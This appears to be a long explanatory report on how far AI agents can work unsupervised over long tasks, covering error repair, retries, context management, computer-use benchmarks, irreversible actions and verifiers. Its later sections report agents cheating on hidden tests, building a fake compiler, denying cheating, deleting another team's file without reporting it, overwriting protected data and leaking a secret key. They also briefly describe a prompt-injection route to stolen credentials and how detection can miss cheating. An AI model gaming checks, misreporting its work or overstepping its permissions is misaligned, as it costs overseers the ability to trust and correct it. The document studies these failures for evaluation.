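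In a result that resembles Zhao's, one model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to finish even the first part of the job in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% at the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes that the model never recovered from, but the failure rate would also rise if long tasks were harder from the start. The harness may have contributed too, because it ended attempts that used too many steps or tokens or kept repeating the same action. On long tasks, none of the ten models did better with a simple notepad for recording findings, and six did worse.

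### Repairing errors

The compounding formula's most pessimistic assumption is that every error is fatal. Programmers make many mistakes and still finish programs because they find and fix most of them. Suppose an agent errs on one step in 1,000, and a check after each step catches 90% of the errors in time for the agent to correct them. The failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A check that catches 99% of errors raises that chance to 99%.

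If the check comes only after every 100 steps, and the agent redoes any stretch that fails, the chance of success is still about 90%, with roughly a tenth more work. This assumes that a second try at a stretch is independent of the first and that the agent goes back to a point known to be good. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a 48-step problem as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short problem. Such a restart removes both the wrong value and the record of how the agent reached it.

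METR's original paper reported that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had tended to repeat actions that had already failed. People may still be better at it. In METR's data, the human success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the half-life model, it should have been about 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that they might be correcting earlier errors. He also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly on longer tasks even if nobody corrected anything.

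How much repair helps depends on the share of errors that the check catches. Automatic tests catch some kinds reliably, but where there are no tests, the agent has to notice its own mistakes.

### Retrying and consistency

An operator can also deal with failure by running the whole task again. Researchers use three measures, which answer different practical needs:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
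- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It matters when a verifier can pick out the success, as in a search for a security flaw.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed. It matters when every attempt counts, as with an agent that handles customers' refunds.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1−p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. With p = 50% and five attempts, pass@k is about 97% and pass^k is about 3%.

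Agents' attempts are far from independent, as GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved, never solved and sometimes solved showed. If each group is a third of the tasks and GPT-5 solves the mixed ones half the time, the figures become:

| Measure | Independent attempts | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Any of five | 97% | 66% |
| All five | 3% | 34% |

Five attempts therefore help much less than they seem to, even with a perfect verifier. But the agent is much more consistent than its 50% average suggests. An operator who knew which tasks it always solves could confidently give it those tasks, though the average score doesn't identify them.

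The same pattern appears elsewhere. Khanal and colleagues cite results from τ-bench, a test that includes retail customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that compares the task length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon, with the length at which four attempts all succeed half the time. The second is about 2.4 times shorter. The half-life model would make it four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard. At the measured ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed in all four attempts half the time on tasks of about 17 hours.

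### A million steps without an error

Retrying works far better when an agent can retry one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models trying to write out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks.

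MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a language model, in this case OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4.1 mini.

1. The call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.
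3. The system keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. That answer becomes the starting point for the next move.

If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single vote per move would have almost no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs slightly more votes per step. MAKER completed the puzzle without errors.

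The method works only if the pieces are small. If each call had to produce many moves, fully correct answers would still match but would become rare, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

A million correct steps is a remarkable result, but it is little evidence of whether an agent could carry out a month-long software project. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out what to do. The steps were all of the same kind, and their number was known in advance. A short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed, whereas a programmer's next decision may depend on something learned days earlier. Each move also had exactly one right answer, so the system could count identical replies as votes. That would not work for software designs, because two good ones would not be identical. Meyerson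 and colleagues present the puzzle as a test of execution and leave the harder problem of dividing up an unfamiliar task to later work. Their first attempt at that problem, using multiplication of large numbers, was promising but preliminary.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. Even in this uniform puzzle, some moves were much more error-prone than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Before the system discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent. If a project contains a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way, more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

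## Keeping track of the work and operating a computer

A large software project can't be summed up in a few lines for the next model call, the way MAKER's puzzle can. Continuity, the third premise, requires that on day five the agent still have access to the user's request, its decisions from day one and the reasons for them, and a record of which parts are unfinished. It also requires that the agent's computer be in working order, with its files intact and its logins valid.

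### When the context window fills

A harness can make room in a full context window in several ways:

- **Summarising**, which developers call compaction. The same agent continues from the shortened record.
- **Trimming.** The harness deletes selected items, such as the output of old commands, and keeps the rest.
- **Clearing and restarting.** The harness discards the whole record and starts a fresh agent with a note on the state of the work and the next steps.

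Each method discards text before anyone knows which details later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that a discarded detail cannot be recovered unless the harness has stored the original elsewhere.

The best method has changed as models have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it neared what it took to be the end of its context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summaries alone did not fix this, so Anthropic's harness cleared the record and restarted. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and Anthropic dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, an agent spent over two hours building a music program without the harness dividing the job into stages.

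### A five-day project in many sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared a long-running agent to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Even Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality result when it had only automatic summaries and an instruction to build a copy of claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot.

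Suppose an agent tries to build everything on the first day of a five-day job, and its context window fills halfway through a feature. The code is still on the disk, but the plan for the other half was only in the session's record. In the next session, the agent has to guess what the plan was, and it spends much of its time getting the basic program to run again. Anthropic saw this happen even when the agent was given a summary of the earlier work, because the summaries did not always include clear instructions.

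A summary can also record a decision but leave out the reason for it. Say that in the first session an agent stored conversations on the server because the user wanted to read them on two devices, but the summary mentioned only the server. On day three, an agent in another session finds the server slow and moves the conversations into the browser. The program passes its tests on one machine, and nobody notices that the user can no longer read the conversations on both devices.

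By day four, most of the visible features work, and a new session reports that the job is finished. This is the second failure Anthropic reported. The original instruction did not list the features of a finished site, so the session has nothing to check the site against.

Anthropic's solution was to keep this information in files. The first session only prepares the project. It writes a script that starts the program, a progress log, and a list of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it and each marked as failing. It also sets up Git, a program that keeps every saved version of the code with a message about what changed. Every later session then follows a routine, which ZhiKe AI, in *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, summarises roughly as follows:

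1. Read the progress log and the Git history.
2. Choose the most important unfinished feature from the list.
3. Start the program and run a basic test, to make sure the last session did not leave it broken.
4. Build the one feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Save the code in Git with a description, and update the log.

The feature list makes it harder for the agent to call the work finished too early, and the log and Git history make half-finished work easier to resume. The requirement about two devices would still be lost unless the agent had written it down in the first session. The agent writes the feature list by expanding a one-line instruction, so a misunderstanding at the start carries over into every later session.

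### How much durable files help

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of such files in a system called AiScientist. An orchestrator calls on specialist agents that study a research paper, plan the work, write the code and run the experiments. A specialist called a second time has to pick up its own earlier work, and the specialists all have to work from the same evidence. Chen and colleagues call the first requirement role continuity and the second project continuity.

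AiScientist handles both through shared files. Each specialist receives a short instruction and a map of the files, and opens the ones it needs. It then writes the details of its work to the files and sends the orchestrator a brief summary. Agents can add to the logs of experiments and code changes but can't overwrite them. The system keeps older versions of plans and analyses alongside the current one. Only short-lived control information can be replaced without keeping the old version.

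Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on two benchmarks, giving it 24 hours and one graphics processor per task. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and MLE-Bench Lite consists of data-science competitions with medals. With the model GLM-5, AiScientist scored 33.7% on PaperBench, compared with 22.6% for the better of two simpler agents using the same model. Without the shared files, its PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points, and the share of MLE-Bench Lite competitions in which it won a medal fell from 82% to 50%.

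AiScientist still beat the simpler agents by 4.7 points on PaperBench after losing its shared files. This makes it less likely that the test exaggerated the files' value because the system was designed around them. On MLE-Bench Lite, AiScientist without the files still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. The files therefore seem to matter more for improving a solution over many rounds than for getting a first version to work. In one 23-hour run, on a competition to detect insulting comments, AiScientist went through 74 rounds of experiments without human help and improved on its best result 18 times.

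These results seem to conflict with those of Khanal and colleagues, who found that a simple notepad didn't help models on long tasks. But AiScientist's files are much more structured, with rules about which agents read and write each one, and its tasks run for a day, so there is more to keep track of. Because of the 24-hour limit, the experiment can't show whether the files would still be in good order after a week.

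Preserving more of the record can also do harm. *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, tested agents in three simulated environments whose rules they had to discover by experiment. Standard runs average more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens, and runs in the heaviest setting average more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. Human participants scored much higher than agents running on the leading models of the time, and simply scaling up did not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues sorted the agents' errors into eight types and traced them to two main causes: gaps in basic abilities and "in-context locking", in which an agent stays committed to an early idea that is already in its record.

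Locking and forgetting need opposite remedies. A fresh start can free an agent from a bad assumption, as it did for the small model in Zhao's arithmetic test, but only if the assumption is not in the notes. If a progress file records a wrong conclusion as settled, every later session will start with that error.

### Keeping the machine running

Files are also lost if the machine holding them fails. Anthropic's hosted service originally ran each agent, along with the harness and the record of the session, in a single container, which is an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also found it hard to tell a bug in the harness from a network fault or a failed container, because all three looked the same from outside.

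Anthropic has since separated the harness from the container and now keeps the record in a log stored outside both. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the container fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new container. The agent can also use the log to look up passages that have dropped out of its context window. But the log alone does not restore files that existed only in the failed container, so the agent still needs to save its work elsewhere.

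### Commands and screens

Agents do most of the work described so far through a command line, typing commands and reading the replies. This suits a language model because both are text, and a failed command usually returns an error message. Many office programs and websites have only a visual interface, so the agent looks at a screenshot, works out where the right button is and clicks there.

The standard test of this skill has been OSWorld, a set of short tasks on a desktop computer. When it appeared in 2024, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best agent 12%, according to systems-analysis.ru. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version. The research group Epoch AI noted that agents can do much of OSWorld with typed commands and short programs, so the scores measure more than clicking.

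The scores also contain errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of those cases the scoring program had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken. If that rate held for OSWorld, a score of 83% should be closer to 86%. But when *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the end result, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 83.4% to 75.7%. Agents still clicked in the wrong place and took actions unrelated to the goal.

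The bigger limitation of OSWorld is that its tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released a test with much longer tasks, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount on receipts that show several, checking the bank account, and recovering an employee number from an old report. While it works, a new email changes the claim.

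Each task has about 27 checks on the final state of the computer. A task counts as complete only if all of them pass, while the partial score gives weighted credit for each one. The results so far are:

| Model | Version of the tasks | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
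| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026, offline subset | Not reported | 72.6% |

XLANG Lab ran the June tests. The August figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI published Astra's, and Vellum, a software company, relayed Anthropic's. They are not directly comparable with the June figures or with each other. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, and OpenAI used only part of the task set. Even so, the rise over about three months is too large to come only from changes in the test. OpenAI also reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

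For unsupervised work, the share of tasks an agent completes matters more than its partial score. An expense claim with one wrong field may not be paid, even if every other field is right. Steel.dev lists an agent from the company Simular that had a partial score of 73% but completed only 28% of tasks.

AI agents are still much worse at operating computers than at programming. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, but its successor, Opus 4.7, completed fewer than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take longer than 163 minutes. The two results aren't directly comparable, because XLANG Lab built known difficulties into the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and scored them strictly. But they support METR's earlier finding that horizons for operating a computer by sight are far shorter.

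The time a person needs was also a poor guide to how hard short tasks were for the agents. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. One reason is that the agents react slowly. On a travel site in the test, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person follows it and closes it without thinking, but the agent takes a screenshot, reasons about it and clicks where the close button was several seconds earlier.

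Most failures had less to do with controlling the computer than with managing the task. XLANG Lab found that agents lost track of instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they could have asked the simulated user, and submitted work without checking it. Less than 7% of the agents' activity went to finding and fixing their own errors. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, who worked on the benchmark, described agents forgetting by step 300 a number they had read near the start. Qian's audit also found more failures of planning and checking than of carrying out actions. Reading the screen more accurately would therefore not be enough to fix most of these runs, but the structured notes that helped AiScientist might help.

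### Logins, outages and changed pages

The live web adds problems that OSWorld 2.0 deliberately leaves out. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, because real sites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset between attempts. An agent working for a week may meet all of these problems. A page may change during the week, or a site may require a new login when nobody is there to log in.

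The harness can take over some of this work. In Anthropic's hosted service, a separate program stores the login credentials for outside services and makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never handles a password. If a tool fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again. But no harness can guarantee that a site will let an automated visitor in, and the run is no longer unsupervised if a person has to confirm a login partway through.

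### Actions that can't be undone

If an agent gives a wrong answer, whoever notices can discard it and run the agent again. The loss is the cost of the attempt, plus any harm done before someone noticed. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a file, sends a payment or publishes a password, running it again does not undo the damage, and each retry could cause more. If one run in 1,000 destroys something important, a company making 1,000 runs a day should expect about one such loss a day.

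XLANG Lab documented how an agent can damage data during ordinary office work. In one task, agents had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 edited the file directly instead of using the spreadsheet program, and it overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. Opus 4.7 used the program and left the existing data intact, but it missed a message approving one of the purchases. Opus 4.7's mistake is easy to fix by adding the missing purchase, but in a company's live records, restoring the row GPT-5.5 overwrote would have required another copy of the data.

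This happened on a test machine, so nobody lost real data. The same is true of several other cases in the study:

- An agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly forced the office program LibreOffice to close, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.
- An agent saw that a computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk completely.
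- An agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site together with a secret key that gave access to another service.

In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. These shortcuts are often harmless and sometimes efficient, but they also skip the warnings and locks that programs put in front of human users, as happened with the protected row.

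Backups make it possible to undo some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. With an earlier copy of the spreadsheet, someone could restore the row in minutes, and Git does the same for code. The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can delete that too. Someone also has to notice the damage before the good copies expire. Backups can't recall an email or a payment, or make a published key secret again. The key's owner has to cancel it, and someone may already have used it.

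Limited permissions can prevent the damage entirely. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete anything. Anthropic keeps credentials away from where the agent's code runs mainly because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. In the earlier design, an attacker only had to get the model to look up the credentials in its own container, and could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions.

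Hiding a credential from an agent does not limit what the agent does with the access. Under Anthropic's arrangement, an agent can upload code without ever seeing the password for the code-sharing site, but it could still upload a secret key along with the code. Preventing that requires narrower permissions or a check on each upload. Narrower permissions also reduce what an agent can finish alone. For example, an agent that can draft payments but not send them is much safer, but it can't pay bills when no one is there to send them.

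Newer models may need these limits less often. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But we can infer little from this test about accidents like the overwritten row, where the agent had permission to edit the file but edited it badly.

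## Knowing whether the work is right

The GPT-5.5 agent that overwrote a protected spreadsheet row needed edit access to the file to do its job, so only a check on the result could have caught the mistake. When no person is supervising the run to make that check, a verifier has to decide which work to keep, what the agent must redo and when the job is finished.

The fourth premise, checking, rests on the idea that such a run is only as good as its verifier. An agent that was almost always right would be an exception, because it could deliver good work unchecked. But an agent that completes a week-long task about half the time produces a mixture, and the verifier determines how much of the bad work gets through. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right work with probability a and wrong work with probability b. Then

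share of accepted work that is right = pa ÷ (pa + (1−p)b)

Suppose a verifier accepts all correct work and 10% of wrong work. If the agent is right half the time, 91% of the accepted work is correct. If the task is harder and the agent is right only 5% of the time, that share falls to 34%. A verifier that is good enough for short jobs may therefore be far too weak for long ones. Retrying until something passes does not improve these shares. If the agent can't do the task at all, there is a 65% chance that the verifier will accept a wrong answer within ten attempts.

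These figures apply only if wrong work passes the check by chance. If an agent works towards passing the check, deliberately or not, more of its wrong work will get through.

### Kinds of verifier

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a program that calculates its payroll. It could check the result in five ways.

A formal proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. Someone states in a formal language what the program must compute, and the agent supplies a proof that its code meets that statement for every possible input. A small, well-understood program then checks each step of the proof. But if the formal statement for a payroll program contains the wrong overtime rules, the checker will accept a valid proof for code that calculates the wrong pay.

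A test suite runs the program on chosen cases and compares the results with the expected ones. Coding agents rely on tests more than on any other check because tests are fast and inexpensive to run, and programmers write them anyway. Tests don't show whether the program handles cases that nobody thought of, such as an employee in a payroll program who changes jobs mid-month.

A second model can judge the work by reading the code or by using the program as a clerk would. It can assess things that are hard to write a test for, such as whether a payslip makes sense. It can also be wrong, and if it is the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

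The agent can catch many everyday slips by reviewing its own work. But a model that misread the pay rules when it wrote the program is likely to misread them again when it checks. Its account of what it did may also be false. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

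Finally, feedback from the world can show whether the work is right. If the program underpays people, they will complain on payday. This feedback covers the cases that matter to the company, but it arrives after the wrong payments have gone out, and people who were overpaid are unlikely to complain. In other work, the feedback takes seconds. For example, an agent trying to make a program run faster can time it.

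### Twenty large projects under strict checks

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these verifiers in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 software projects that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get two to ten hours. Eight of the projects involve rebuilding or extending existing software, such as translating the server-management system Kubernetes into another programming language. Five ask for a working copy of a well-known product, such as the chat program Slack. Another five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems.

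Most tasks come with visible tests that the agent can run any number of times, while stricter hidden checks decide the score. The Kubernetes task has about 3,600 tests. Another task compares the agent's program with an existing one on more than 68,000 points. For four of the product copies, a second agent also operates the program in a browser. According to ZenML, a software company, this agent logs in, creates channels and posts messages in the Slack task, then grades the results against a list of criteria. The lower of the two scores counts, so a program that passes every automatic test still fails if a person couldn't use it.

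Desai and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. The runs used a mean of 27.2 million tokens and a median of 7.6 million, and the longest used 877 million. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 26% of the tasks. These results are from June 2026 and predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Desai notes in *SWE-Marathon*, a talk on the benchmark, that the leaderboard has changed since then.

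In their summary, Desai and colleagues blame many of the failures on agents that checked their own work poorly, declared a task infeasible or stopped too early. Their detailed count covers 526 failures from half of the tasks:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent cheated | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 7.6% |
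| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Poor checking is the smallest category, but 524 of the 526 failures showed some sign of it. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because any agent that submits broken code has failed to notice the problem. GPT-5.5 classified the runs, including its own. Some of the timeouts may be due to the test's design, since agents did not know how much time they had.

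The causes of failure differed between models. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code never cheated in this sample, but poor checking was the main cause of 20% of its failures, the highest share of any combination of model and harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex cheated in 24% of its failures and stopped early in 15%. In a simpler open-source harness, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures. An operator therefore can't rely on either model's report that a project is finished.

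Runs that used more tokens did not pass more often. Among runs on the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Agents also got stuck repeating the same action, in one run 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 42% to 3% as the longest streak of identical actions grew. A harness could easily detect such streaks without evaluating the work, and use them as a warning that a long run has stalled.

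In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to get around the checks. The hidden checks rejected all 132 of those submissions, which is good evidence that careful designers can build a verifier that resists agents for hours. However, a language model helped to find the cheating by reading records of the runs, so a cheat that left no trace in them would have counted as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound.

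SWE-Marathon also put far more work into its checks than most projects do. Before accepting a task, it used an agent to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and fixed the weaknesses the agent found. It cites a study in which more than 15% of the tasks in five established benchmarks had checks that agents could exploit. A company's ordinary test suite is probably closer to the checks in those benchmarks than to SWE-Marathon's.

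### Passing the visible tests

An ordinary test suite is what Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set out to examine. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group the results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. The measure is

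gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran on, but their results on the hidden tests varied by model. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. On tasks that need under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

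The 28-point figure is not a reliable forecast for any one project. In the detailed analysis, the figure is 27 points and describes the worst tenth of runs. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, as a small program can have more complicated interactions between its parts than a large one that divides neatly. The trend also has to flatten eventually because a gap can't exceed 100 points. For long runs, the important finding is that the worst cases become much worse as projects grow, while the visible test results stay almost perfect.

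Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but deliberate cheating was rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not find columns that the code for joining tables had created. The visible tests did not require the two parts to share information. The agent built what those tests checked, but the user is left with much the same result as if it had cheated.

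In the clearest case of deliberate cheating, the verifier also made the run worse. An agent was asked to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a fake that stored the answers to the visible tests and scored 97% on those but zero on the hidden tests. The harness kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the fake.

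Writing better tests sometimes helps. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and do little when the agent finds the work too hard. Even a large suite can miss a whole category of requirement. A C compiler built by Claude agents passed a standard suite of over 900 programs but accepted invalid code that it should have rejected. The suite contains only valid programs, so it didn't test for this.

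Giving the agent more time did not reliably close the gap between apparent and real success either. In an earlier study, the same team had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The team counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the full workload it was meant for. The gap grew from 26% of tasks after ten steps to 58% after a hundred.

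In the earlier study, researchers also prompted the agents at intervals to check the run for signs that they were gaming the measure. At the best settings, this reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to about 60%. At two other settings it didn't help, and on a second set of problems one version raised the rate from 44% to 65%. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, which included Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier one and Opus 4.6 in SpecBench. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's best would probably do better, but no model in the study closed the gap.

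### How often models cheat

Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The 50% horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

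| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. That may understate the model's ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the runs where it cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so the 270-hour figure almost certainly results from the cheating.

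Newer models cheat much less on the tests that exist. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Some of the figures below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

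| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

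Even a low rate of cheating per task can matter over a long project. If a project had 100 tasks like these, each with the same independent chance of cheating, an agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks would cheat at least once in 55% of projects, and one that cheats on 4.1% would do so in 98%. Real cheating probably clusters in particular kinds of task, which would make these figures too high for some projects and too low for others.

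How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents running on six leading models that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. METR also believes that a task's wording influences how much a model cheats. An operator who tells an agent to keep going until the tests pass may therefore be encouraging it to cheat.

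Every published rate depends on detecting the cheating, and detection methods are imperfect. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of runs, covering 54 types of cheating, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection unreliable too, and instead plants shortcuts in the benchmark's tasks so that software can record whether an agent takes one. This gives dependable counts for the planted shortcuts, but not for any the designers didn't foresee.

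METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, tests from outside the company could not show whether they had become better behaved or had learned to avoid detection. The low rates for the GPT-6.2 models could have either explanation. OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face incident also showed improvement, but it too counts only the behaviour that OpenAI can detect.

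### Seventeen million lines of checked proof

Mathematics offers the best case for checking long work automatically, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language called Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

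Nobody could have read it all, but nobody needed to. Within a day, Lean's users had certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
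2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) repeated the machine checks on all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. Claude Code ran the checks using Lean and a second, independent checker, so the result didn't depend on Claude's opinion of the proof.

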